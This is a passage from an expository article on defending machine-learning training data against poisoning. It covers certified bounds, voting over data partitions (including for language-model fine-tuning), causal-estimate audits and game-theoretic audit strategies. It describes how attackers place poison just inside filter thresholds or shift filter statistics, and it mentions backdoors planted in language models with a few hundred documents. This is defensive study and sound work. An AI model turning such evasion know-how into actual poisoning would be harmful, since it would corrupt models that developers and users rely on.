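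The search alternates between finding the feasible example that the current model fits worst and adjusting the model to fit it better. After εn rounds, the examples found make up a real attack. Training on that attack gives a lower limit on M to compare with the upper one. For convex losses such as the hinge loss, which have no false low points where training could get stuck, the two limits converge as the dataset grows.

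#### Images, film reviews and a corrupted filter

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter class averages computed from clean data. On MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, they certified that 30% poison could not raise the error rate above 7%. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, the limit was 10%. None of the attacks they ran on either dataset raised the error rate above 4%.

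The same kind of filter failed on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews described by which of 89,527 words they contain. Adding 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The averages of positive and negative reviews lie close together, and thousands of irrelevant words let an attacker build examples that pass the filter and still mislead the classifier. The upper limit on the damage was also well above the damage from the best attack found, so the worst case may be higher than 23%.

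A real defender can only compute the averages from contaminated data. The attacker can shift those averages to rotate the line along which the slab test measures, so that examples far outside the original feasible set pass. With 30% poison, the error rate rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. Both datasets remained certifiably safe with up to 5% poison.

The calculation needs the clean data, so a defender can't run it on a dataset already under suspicion. Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a design-stage tool for comparing filters on datasets known to be clean. It also bounds only the average error, so an attack on one chosen input could succeed while the average error stays far below 7%.

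### Voting over disjoint parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify individual answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of *k* parts by a fixed formula that depends only on that example. For images, they used the sum of the pixel values.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let all *k* models vote on every new input, and return the most popular answer.

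A planted example lands in one part, so it can affect only one model and one vote. Levine and Feizi assume the worst case, in which that example gives the attacker full control of the vote.

Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and 600 models classify a picture as a truck, 350 as a deer and 50 as something else. The attacker does best by turning "truck" votes into "deer" votes, each of which narrows the lead of 250 by two. After 125 planted examples the vote is tied at 475 each. If the tie-breaking rule favours "truck", 125 planted examples cannot change the answer, and if it favours "deer", the guarantee covers 124. In general, the certificate is

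ρ = ⌊(n_c − max_{c′ ≠ c}(n_{c′} + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

Here n_c is the number of votes for the winning class *c*, and the term 1[c′ < c] adds a vote to any rival that would win a tie. Altering an example counts as one deletion plus one addition, since the altered version may land in a different part. A certificate of 125 therefore covers only 62 alterations.

This argument works even if the poison looks ordinary and the attacker knows the assignment formula, the training method and all the clean data. The defender doesn't need clean data, because the vote margin alone shows how many examples someone would have to add or remove to change the answer. But training must be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

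The tests used the full MNIST set of 60,000 handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The median certificate in the table is the attack size at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset and attack | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, additions and deletions | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, additions and deletions | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
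| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, changed labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, changed labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

No certificate can exceed *k*/2, so large ones require many parts, which leaves less data for each model. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered the median certificate because the weaker models agreed less often. The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then learn general visual features from the whole set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need dividing up. Even so, a certificate of 392 changed labels is far short of the 1,500 that Dey and Islam's attacker changed in a dataset of the same size.

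*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later version that uses each example in several models, in a planned pattern, and obtains somewhat larger certificates. Further changes to the voting scheme may not add much, however. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor, provided that the voting models learn as much as possible from their data.

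#### The cost for large models

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested voting on a dataset of 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, three models voting were right 35.9% of the time, and sixteen were right only 18.3% of the time. With sixteen models, the vote could be certified against at most eight poisoned images. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower to suit its smaller share of the data, and total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9. But sixteen models took six to eight times as long as one to classify the test images.

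Both drawbacks would be prohibitive for a large language model. Graf and colleagues' figure for planting a backdoor was 250 documents. Certifying a single word of output against that many would require the winning word to lead by at least 500 votes. The developer would need at least 500 separate language models, each trained on at most a five-hundredth of the corpus, and would have to run all of them for every word. Each would be far weaker than one model trained on everything.

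Voting is more feasible for the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, but generated text is harder to certify because a language model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, based on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token doesn't hold if the attacker can change the second. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote on one token at a time and use the smallest certificate of any token in the answer. They also calculate how many examples an attacker would need to produce one specific harmful answer, since most changes of wording do no harm.

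The largest test split 50,000 examples of a model calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate model, with about a billion parameters, on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to get a different valid tool call. On one graphics processor, the time per response rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. All 500 models also started from the same pretrained model, so poison in its original training data could sway every vote at once.

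Free-form answers were harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained models on those parts. They could guarantee the exact wording of only about the first six to eight tokens of an answer, on average, against a single changed example.

### The worst movement of a single estimate

The result that needs protecting may be a single number in a research report, such as the estimated effect of a treatment. Medical and policy studies often calculate this estimate from records pooled from many hospitals or contractors, some of which could add misleading records. Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, calculates how far a given number of added records could move such an estimate. Kim uses "audit" to mean an assessment of how vulnerable the estimate is, which doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with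 the data.

The estimate relies on two fitted models. One predicts a person's outcome with treatment, μ₁(X), and without it, μ₀(X), from characteristics X such as age. The other predicts the probability e(X) that such a person receives the treatment. A treated person with outcome Y then gets the score

φ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + (Y − μ₁(X)) / e(X)

Untreated people get a similar score, and the estimate ψ̂ is the average score over everyone. Dividing by e(X) gives more weight to kinds of people who rarely receive the treatment, which also gives an attacker more influence over the estimate. If e(X) is 2%, any gap between the person's actual and predicted outcome is multiplied by fifty.

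The analyst first declares a catalogue of plausible records and sets caps on how many can come from each contributor, each site and the whole network. Kim then holds the data preparation and both fitted models fixed. Under that assumption, each added record contributes a known amount, d = φ − ψ̂, whatever else the attacker adds. The algorithm ranks the catalogue by *d* and accepts records from the top, skipping any that would break a cap. With *n* original records and *k* added ones, the largest upward movement is

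B(k) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / (n + k)

where d₁ to d_k belong to the first *k* accepted records. For downward movement, the signs are reversed. Kim proves that this is the exact worst case as long as the caps nest, with each contributor belonging to one site and each site to one network. One pass through the list gives the whole curve, including the smallest number of records that would overturn a conclusion.

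Analysts usually refit both models when new records arrive, which can undo much of the attack's effect. Kim simulated studies with a true effect of 0.5. As the attacker's budget grew from 0.5% to 5% of the records, the exact worst case rose from 0.57 to 2.25 with the models fixed, but the attacks Kim ran with refitting moved the estimate by only 0.35 to 0.51. Kim also derives a guaranteed limit that allows for refitting, but it is too large to be useful, typically at least 10,000 times the observed movement.

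The estimates still moved a lot. In a study of 1,566 people, Kim estimated that quitting smoking added 3.40 kg of weight over ten years. Adding 16 chosen records and refitting the models lowered that estimate by 1.34 kg or raised it by 1.48 kg, about three times its standard error. With 5% added records, the estimated effect fell almost to zero. These figures come from attacks Kim carried out, so a better choice of records from the same catalogue might do more damage.

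### How far the guarantees reach

Critics of certificates object that each one applies to a narrower problem than the defender has. The 2017 derivation requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Voting covers a few poisoned examples in hard tasks and a few hundred in easy ones. Kim's audit covers only added records from the declared catalogue, but a real attacker may add records outside it or alter records already in the training data.

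The worst damage that poison can do is hard to compute exactly, even for simple models. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, looked for the most damaging poison on eight datasets, the largest with 4,601 records. Their reformulation gave much tighter bounds on the damage within an hour of computing per problem, but it remained hard to prove that a given attack was the worst possible.

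Supporters can reply that the methods now work on more kinds of model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies ordinary neural networks without voting. At each training step, it calculates the lowest and highest value that every parameter could have if an attacker had changed up to a set number of examples. At the end, it checks whether any model within those ranges would give a different answer. This usually adds less computation than a second training run. However, the ranges are often too wide to be useful, because the calculation assumes the attacker can pick a different set of examples for each parameter, which no real attacker could do. Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes through the data to get a meaningful guarantee.

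Voting can also protect a model well beyond its certificate. Wang and Feizi planted 1,281 images with a one-pixel trigger, and the attack success rate fell from 67% for a single model to 0.4% for sixteen voting together, even though the certificate covers at most eight images. Each model saw only about a sixteenth of the poison, which was too little for it to learn such a faint trigger. When the trigger was a large black patch, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time with the same number of images. Ghitu and Wicker found that voting among language models cut one attack's success rate from 49% to 6%. Neither test used poison designed to defeat voting, so a defender can't count on this extra protection against an adaptive attacker.

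A defender can learn from a certificate which assumptions to enforce, while a good record against known attacks puts no limit on the damage from the next one. If a guarantee holds for up to 200 planted examples, for instance, the defender can try to stop any one source from supplying more than that. This makes certificates worth having for small models, fine-tuning data and published estimates, though they are far from covering the web-scale data used to train large language models. But enforcing a limit doesn't always reduce the damage much. In Kim's simulation of a network of eight sites, strict caps on contributors and sites cut the worst movement by 60% with the models held fixed, but by only 9% after refitting.

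## The case for treating the audit as a game

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated their certificates for a defender who keeps to one method while the attacker studies it. Game theorists ask whether the defender could do better. An attacker can adapt to any fixed rule. For example, an attacker who knows that a filter deletes the 5% of each class furthest from the average will place the poison just inside that limit. An auditor should therefore work out how an attacker would respond to each available rule, and choose the rule that gives the best result after that response. Often the auditor can do better still by choosing among several rules at random.

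### Two tests and one audit

Suppose an auditor can run only one of two tests, A or B. An attacker can build poison that passes A or poison that passes B, but B catches the first kind and A catches the second. The damage in each case is as follows.

| | Auditor runs A | Auditor runs B |
|---|---|---|
| Poison built to pass A | 10 | 0 |
| Poison built to pass B | 0 | 6 |

The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the auditor loses. An auditor who always runs A loses 10, and one who always runs B loses 6, because the attacker tailors the poison to that audit.

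If the auditor runs A with probability p, poison built to pass A does expected damage 10p, and poison built to pass B does 6(1 − p). The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the auditor does best by making them equal, at p = 0.375. The expected damage is then 3.75 for either kind of poison. Choosing at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy. The attacker can make the same calculation and build poison for A 37.5% of the time, so that the auditor expects to lose 3.75 whichever test they run. Neither side can then gain by changing strategy alone, so the two mixed strategies form an equilibrium.

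The auditor can publish the probability of 0.375 but has to hide which test the draw selected. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction for network monitoring, separating an attacker who sees the defender's probabilities from one who sees the configuration in use. If the draw leaked in the two-test game, the attacker would do 10 points of damage 37.5% of the time and 6 points the rest, for an average of 7.5, which is worse for the auditor than always running B.

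Games also differ in timing. In simultaneous play, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium like the one above. In a commitment game, also called a Stackelberg game, the auditor fixes a strategy first, and the attacker observes it before responding. In zero-sum games, the auditor's optimal strategy is the same in both cases, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, so an auditor in the two-test game should still run A with probability 0.375.

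The saving depends on the assumption that each test catches poison built to evade the other, which the two zeros in the table represent. If mismatched poison still did 4 points of damage, the best mix would run A a quarter of the time and lose 5.5 on average, only slightly less than the 6 lost by always running B. An attacker might also find poison that passes both tests. If it did 5 points of damage whichever test the auditor ran, the expected loss would rise from 3.75 to 5. The assumption may well fail in practice, since Dey and Islam saw no visible gain from switching to a test that their attacker hadn't targeted.

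### A filter with a random threshold

An auditor usually has to choose a threshold as well as a test. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a filter that deletes every example further than a radius θ from the centre of the data. The attacker has N poisoned examples and decides how far out to put each one. An example at distance r does damage E(r) if it survives the filter, and examples further out do more damage. The auditor also loses Γ(θ) from deleting clean examples, a loss that grows as the radius shrinks. The total is

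U = Σ_{r_i ≤ θ} E(r_i) + Γ(θ)

The auditor wants U to be small and the attacker wants it to be large. Ou and Samavi show that fixed choices are unstable by working out each side's best response to the other:

1. The auditor fixes a radius, and the attacker puts all the poison just inside it.
2. The auditor shrinks the radius slightly, which removes all the poison and only a few clean examples.
3. The attacker moves the poison inwards again, and the auditor follows.
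4. Eventually, shrinking the radius further would cost more in clean data than it would save. The filter now catches no poison and deletes clean data, so the auditor's best response is to switch it off.
5. The attacker moves the poison back to the outer edge, and the cycle starts again.

The two sides' best responses can meet at only one point, and only if the distance at which poison starts to do damage exactly equals the distance at which a tighter filter stops being worthwhile. Ou and Samavi consider this coincidence too rare to matter, so they formally claim only that an equilibrium in fixed strategies is "very unlikely to exist".

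An equilibrium in mixed strategies does exist, by a general theorem about games whose payoffs can jump. In it, the auditor draws the radius at random from at least two values. The probabilities must make every radius in the mixture equally profitable for the attacker:

E(θ) × (probability that poison at distance θ survives) = the same number for every θ in the mixture

If poison at one boundary did less expected damage than poison at the others, the attacker would never use that boundary, and the auditor could loosen the filter there at no risk. Suppose the auditor's mixture has two radii, and poison that survives at the outer one does twice as much damage as poison at the inner one. Poison at the inner radius always survives, so for the expected damage to be equal, poison at the outer radius must survive half the time. The auditor therefore uses the looser filter half the time.

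Their algorithm finds an approximate mixture as follows:

1. Estimate E and Γ for every share of the data that the filter might delete, and estimate N.
2. Start with a chosen number of radii.
3. Set their probabilities so that all the boundaries are equally profitable.
4. Calculate the expected loss, which is N × E(r_min) plus the average of Γ over the mixture. Here r_min is the tightest radius. Poison placed there always survives, and no other placement does better.
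5. Adjust the radii to lower this loss, and repeat from step 3 until it stops falling.

Ou and Samavi tested the algorithm on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. They tried fixed filters of various strengths, each against poison placed just inside that filter's boundary. They then tried mixtures. A mixture of two filters, which deleted 5.8% of the data with probability 51.2% and 15.7% of it otherwise, gave 85.6% accuracy. A mixture of three gave 86.1%. Both beat every fixed filter, and adding a fourth and fifth filter made little difference.

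This is modest evidence. The test set had 1,381 emails, so the gain from the third radius was about seven emails. The model also assumes that poison barely moves the centre of the data. Ou and Samavi justify this by supposing that the share of poison is small, but 20% is not small. They estimated E and Γ from the results with fixed filters, which they list as a limitation, and the probabilities suggest that the estimates were rough. Under the equal-profit condition, the two-radius mixture implies that poison at the looser boundary does about twice the damage of poison at the tighter one. The three-radius mixture implies three times the damage, although its loosest and tightest filters are almost the same as those in the two-radius mixture.

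Randomized strategies also arise when an auditor judges a whole batch of data at once. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) considers a source that may be honest or hostile. An honest source draws n samples from a known distribution p, while a hostile one draws them from another distribution q of its choosing and incurs a penalty that depends on q. The auditor wants to avoid both missed attacks and false alarms, so the game isn't zero-sum. An equilibrium in fixed strategies may not exist here either, but one in randomized strategies always does.

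In that equilibrium the attacker may have to randomise, but the auditor can use a single likelihood-ratio test. The auditor flags the batch if it is more than γ times as probable under the attacker's mixture as under the clean distribution p, where γ reflects how common attacks are and how much harm false alarms do. If p is far enough from the attacker's options, the auditor's errors shrink exponentially as n grows. The model doesn't cover an attacker who can copy p exactly or an auditor who doesn't know what clean data looks like.

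### Playing the same game many times

Many systems keep collecting data, so the same auditor and attacker may meet repeatedly. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models a collector who receives data in rounds and trims everything above some percentile. The attacker knows where the collector trimmed in the previous round. Each side can be gentle or harsh. The payoffs below are made-up numbers that fit the paper's conditions, with the collector's payoff first.

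| | Attacker plants mild poison | Attacker plants extreme poison |
|---|---|---|
| Collector trims lightly | −3, 2 | −11, 10 |
| Collector trims heavily | −8, 0 | −8, 0 |

If the collector and the attacker play only once, a collector who trims lightly will face extreme poison and lose 11. The collector therefore trims heavily and loses 8, and the attacker gets nothing. Both would be better off with light trimming and mild poison. This is possible because the game isn't zero-sum. Heavy trimming destroys clean data, which hurts the collector without helping the attacker.

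Repeating the game can make restraint worthwhile, as long as neither side knows which round is the last. In a known final round, the attacker has nothing to lose by planting extreme poison. The collector expects this, so restraint in the round before is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Fu and colleagues propose two rules for the collector. Under the one they call Tit-for-tat, the collector trims lightly until a round's data fails a quality check, and from then on trims heavily for good. The attacker compares the long-run value of restraint with that of cheating. Let g be the gain from a round of cheating, δ the amount the attacker gives up per round by showing restraint, d the value of the next round relative to the current one, and p the chance that cheating passes the check. Restraint is worth (g − δ)/(1 − d) in total and cheating is worth g/(1 − dp),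 so the attacker holds back if

δ < g(d − dp)/(1 − dp)

For example, if g is 10, d is 0.9 and p is 0.5, cheating is worth about 18.2 in total, and restraint is worth more if it brings in at least 1.82 per round. If cheating always passes the check, p is 1 and restraint is never worth more than cheating. The same is true when d is 0, which describes an attacker who needs to succeed only once, such as someone planting a backdoor in a model that the developer will train a single time.

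With permanent punishment, a noisy quality check will eventually fail an innocent round, and the collector will trim heavily from then on. Under the other rule, Elastic, the collector adjusts the next threshold in proportion to the quality of the last round, so a single bad round has only a limited effect.

In the theory behind these rules, Fu and colleagues take it as an axiom that the two sides' payoffs evolve by the principle of least action, which physicists use to derive the path of a moving object. Under the Elastic rule, the payoffs therefore swing back and forth like two weights joined by a spring. Fu and colleagues give no evidence that attackers behave this way, but the condition for restraint above doesn't depend on the axiom.

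One experiment used roughly 40% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, which is far more than most attackers could plant.

Fu and colleagues chose that attack ratio when they trained a classifier on a dataset of 600 examples. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Collector's rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison | 96.8% |
| No trimming | 95.5% |
| Fixed threshold, poison at random positions near it | 95.1% |
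| Fixed threshold, poison just inside it | 94.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96.1% |
| Elastic, weak adjustment | 95.6% |
| Elastic, strong adjustment | 95.7% |

A fixed threshold that the attacker could anticipate did worse than no filter, which supports the main claim of the game-theoretic view. The evidence for the new rules is weaker, because Elastic beat no trimming by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and not trimming was best in separate clustering tests with little poison. Fu and colleagues also scripted the attackers' behavior, so the experiments don't show what an attacker with a different strategy would do.

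### When the attacker may or may not be watching

Outside zero-sum games, whether the attacker sees the auditor's probabilities can matter a great deal. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Its moves are unnamed, but it can naturally be read as an inspection. The auditor's payoff is listed first.

| | Other side cheats | Other side complies |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor doesn't inspect | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
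| Auditor inspects | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Inspecting lowers the auditor's payoff by one point whatever the other side does. In simultaneous play the auditor therefore never inspects, the other side cheats, and the auditor gets 1. If the auditor can instead commit publicly to inspecting half the time, cheating and complying are equally good for the other side, and a slightly higher inspection rate would make complying better. When the auditor inspects half the time and the other side complies, the auditor gets an average of 2.5.

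A commitment to inspect half the time works only if the other side learns of it. Inspecting that often lowers the auditor's payoff by half a point on average, but the auditor gains two points whenever someone who would have cheated sees the policy and complies. The commitment is therefore worth making only if the chance that the other side sees it is above 25%.

Korzhyk and colleagues studied when a defender can ignore this uncertainty in security games, where a defender spreads limited resources over several targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. If the attacker strikes a target, the defender always does better and the attacker worse when that target is covered. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on commitment games to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used it to assign marshals to flights.

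They proved that, against an attacker who strikes one target, any best strategy under commitment is also an equilibrium strategy in simultaneous play, provided the defender is always free to cover fewer targets than a patrol could. The defender can then use that strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. Air marshals lack this freedom because they have to fly complete round trips, but even without it the two kinds of strategy rarely conflict. In random games with ten targets and one attack, the commitment strategy failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of cases.

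The result no longer holds when the attacker can attack several targets at once. Suppose a defender can inspect one of three data sources, and an attacker can poison two. The payoffs below are from an example by Korzhyk and colleagues, with data sources in place of the original targets.

| | Defender, if inspected | Defender, if not | Attacker, if inspected | Attacker, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
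| Source 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| Source 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Source 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on source 1 does severe damage, and inspecting that source barely helps once the attack has happened. In simultaneous play, the defender therefore ignores source 1 and divides inspections between the other two. The attacker poisons source 1 and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. Under commitment, the defender inspects source 1 two-thirds of the time, just enough to make the attacker willing to leave it alone, and loses only 5. These inspections are meant to deter the attacker, so they are wasted if the attacker can't see them.

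Data poisoning often involves many simultaneous attacks rather than one. Someone who plants text in comment sections, for instance, can use thousands of pages at once. In random games with two or three simultaneous attacks, the commitment strategy often wasn't an equilibrium strategy, so an auditor of web data can't assume that one policy suits both attackers who observe it before acting and attackers who don't.

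For such cases, Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game in which the attacker observes the defender's probabilities with chance p_obs. This is a commitment game when p_obs = 1 and a simultaneous game when p_obs = 0. For values in between, the best policy may differ from the best policy in either of those games. They leave the question of how to solve the larger game efficiently to later work.

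If the defender commits to a policy first, the attacker only has to see it and respond, but the defender still has to know what the attacker wants. In simultaneous play, each side has to know the other's payoffs. It is doubtful that a defender would know these things about an anonymous poisoner, but the defender can hedge by planning for several kinds of attacker. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) does this for federated learning, in which many parties train one model together. The defender prepares a policy in advance against different attacker types, then adapts it during training.

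### Deterring the attack

An auditor who can influence the attacker's choices may be able to prevent an attack. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles that jointly train a classifier to recognise false safety messages. The attacker alters 10% of the honest messages on compromised vehicles to resemble false ones but keeps their "honest" label, so the classifier learns to accept similar false messages. The defender looks for messages whose features don't fit their label and relabels or deletes them.

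The game built on this experiment has only two choices per side: attack or not, and defend or not. Let r_A be the attack success rate without the defence and r_D the rate with it, and let c_A and c_D be the costs of attacking and defending. If attacking pays only when the defence is off, and the defence is worth its cost during an attack, both sides randomise:

- probability of attack = c_D / (r_A − r_D)
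- probability of defence = (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D)

If r_A = 0.8, r_D = 0.2, c_A = 0.5 and c_D = 0.3, the probabilities of attack and defence are both 0.5. If the cost of defending, c_D, falls to 0.06, the defender still defends half the time, but the probability of attack falls to 0.1. Lowering this cost thus reduces attacks without changing how often the defender defends, because the attacker has to attack less often to keep the defender indifferent between defending and not defending.

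A small change in the attacker's cost can also change its behaviour abruptly. With the original cost of defending, an attacker whose own cost is 0.19 always attacks, since even a defended model yields 0.2. At a cost of 0.21, the probability of attack drops to 0.5. But the attacker in this game decides only whether to attack and can't redesign the poison to get past the defence, so the figure for r_D comes from a fixed attacker. An adaptive one might raise it.

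Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, found an even sharper jump from a small change in the audit rate itself. They study audits in general, with welfare benefits, loans and taxes as examples, and don't deal with training data. In their model, an agency pays people according to what they report about themselves, audits some of the reports, and fines anyone it catches lying.

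In their simplest example, half the people qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. The fine for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4, and each audit costs the agency 1. If the agency audits a share p of the higher claims, a person who qualifies for 1 can expect 2 − 4p from lying. Everyone who qualifies for 1 therefore lies when p is below 1/4 and tells the truth when it is above. The agency's payoff, which also counts the value of paying the right people, jumps from 1/4 to 15/8 at that threshold.

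The jump means that no audit rate is exactly optimal. At 1/4, people are indifferent and might all lie, so a cautious agency has to go slightly above. But any rate above 1/4 is higher than necessary, because a rate a little closer to 1/4 would deter lying just as well. Das and colleagues give an algorithm that comes as close to the best payoff as the agency likes. They also prove that the agency can't do better by waiting to see the reports before it sets its audit rates, provided that fines rise at most in proportion to payments and that no single person can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports. A poisoner who controls hundreds of examples might well break the last condition.

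Auditors of training data could deter attackers this way only if they could penalize them. In the example, the critical audit rate is the gain from lying divided by the fine, so doubling the fine to 8 would halve the rate to 1/8. A company can refuse to pay a labeller or drop a supplier whose data fails an audit, but a stranger who posts in comment sections loses only the deleted text. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from an undetected attack, even auditing everything won't deter the attacker, and the audit is useful only for catching poison.

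## The case for modelling what the attacker believes and wants

Game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and options, and knows that the other knows. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that this assumption is doubtful in security, where adversaries try to conceal information. Letting each player have a private "type" doesn't fully remove the problem, because the usual solution still assumes that both sides agree on how likely each type is.

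Their alternative is adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender puts probabilities on what the attacker might want and believe, works out the attacker's best choice in each case, and picks the defence that does best on average against the resulting spread of attacks. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, add that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, when many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating.

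### A defender with private information

The calculation depends on whether the attacker sees all, part or none of the defender's choice. Rios Insua and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most common case in security. It also fits most audits of training data, since a contributor may know that an audit exists without knowing how often it runs or what its threshold is.

Let d be the part of the defence that the attacker can see, v the defender's private information, a the attack, and θ the outcome, such as whether the poison survives the audit. The defender has a utility u_D and probabilities p_D, and the attacker has u_A and p_A. The defender's own problem takes three steps:

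1. For each defence and attack, average the defender's utility over the possible outcomes: ψ_D(d, a, v) = ∫ u_D(d, θ, v) p_D(θ | d, a, v) dθ.
2. Average again over the attacks that might follow: ψ_D(d, v) = ∫ ψ_D(d, a, v) p_D(a | d) da.
3. Choose the defence d*(v) with the highest ψ_D(d, v).

The difficult ingredient is p_D(a | d), the probability of each attack given what the attacker can see. To estimate it, the defender solves the attacker's problem:

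1. The attacker doesn't know v but has beliefs about it, p_A(v | d). The expected value of an attack to them is ψ_A(d, a) = ∫∫ u_A(a, θ, v) p_A(θ | d, a, v) p_A(v | d) dθ dv.
2. The defender doesn't know u_A or p_A, so they describe their uncertainty with a distribution F over possible versions of both. They draw many versions from F and find the best attack for each.
3. The share of draws in which attack a came out best is the estimate of p_D(a | d). If a was best in 2,300 of 10,000 draws, the estimate is 0.23.

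The private information v doesn't appear in p_D(a | d), the defender's probability that the attacker chooses action a given defence d, because an attacker who can't see the audit rate can only respond to what they believe it is.

### An attacker who guesses the audit rate

Suppose an attacker chooses the strength s of the poison, from 0 (no attack) to 1. They believe that an audit will happen with probability q, and that an audit catches poison of strength s with probability s, so they expect to be caught with probability qs. They gain Gs if the auditor misses the poison and lose L if the auditor catches it. Their expected payoff is

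(1 − qs)Gs − qsL

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best strength,

s = (G − Lq) / (2Gq)

cut to the range from 0 to 1. The attacker uses full strength if q is at most G/(2G + L) and doesn't attack if q is at least G/L. An attacker who is unsure about q needs only their average estimate, because the payoff is linear in q.

With G = 10 and L = 20, these limits are 25% and 50%:

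| Audit rate the attacker believes in | Value of the formula | Strength chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.17 | 0 |

If poison that the auditor misses does the defender damage equal to 100s, and the true audit rate is r, then the expected damage is 100s(1 − rs), where s depends only on the attacker's belief.

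| Believed rate | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| 30% | 62.2 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 26.7 |
| 40% | 24.4 | 23.1 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At moderate audit rates, damage depends more on the audit rate the attacker expects than on the true rate. An attacker who expects an audit 10% of the time does 50 points of damage even if the defender audits half the time. An attacker who expects an audit 40% of the time does only about 24 points, even if the true rate is 10%. The pattern partly reverses at a true rate of 90%, where a reckless attacker does less damage than a moderately cautious one because the audit catches the reckless attacker's stronger poison more easily.

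Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, also found that a defender benefits from managing the attacker's beliefs, though they studied network defence, not data audits. In their model, the defender does worst when the attacker sees exactly where the intrusion detectors are. If the attacker has to infer the detectors' positions from how often each position has been used, the defender can shape those observations and recover some of the loss.

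A defender who doesn't know what the attacker believes can average over the possibilities. Suppose all four beliefs in the second table are equally likely and an audit costs 20. The average damage is 47.9 − 37.7r, so the defender should always audit, because an audit saves 37.7. A defender convinced that the attacker expects a 40% audit rate would never audit, because the expected damage would be 25 − 6.25r and an audit would save only 6.25. If the attacker actually expects a 10% rate, that defender loses 100, whereas always auditing would have limited the loss to 20.

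### A test on spam

Rios Insua and colleagues report that a standard filter was 88.6% accurate on untouched emails from the Spambase dataset. When an attacker added one word common in legitimate mail to each spam message, accuracy fell to 76.1% and the share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%. A filter that simulated the attacker's choice of word, and accounted for how likely each incoming message was to be a disguised version of another, was 91.9% accurate and let through 17.7% of spam.

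That filter also beat the standard one on untouched mail, which suggests that modelling an opponent can help accuracy generally. But the attacker in this test altered messages sent to a finished filter, and the test assumed that the training data was clean. For poisoning, Rios Insua and colleagues give only a general recipe, in which the defender averages over the ways someone might have altered the training set, working out the original data in each case. A single email has a manageable number of possible originals, but 50,000 training examples have far too many to list, so the defender would need a much simpler description of what attackers do.

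### How suspicious is suspicious enough

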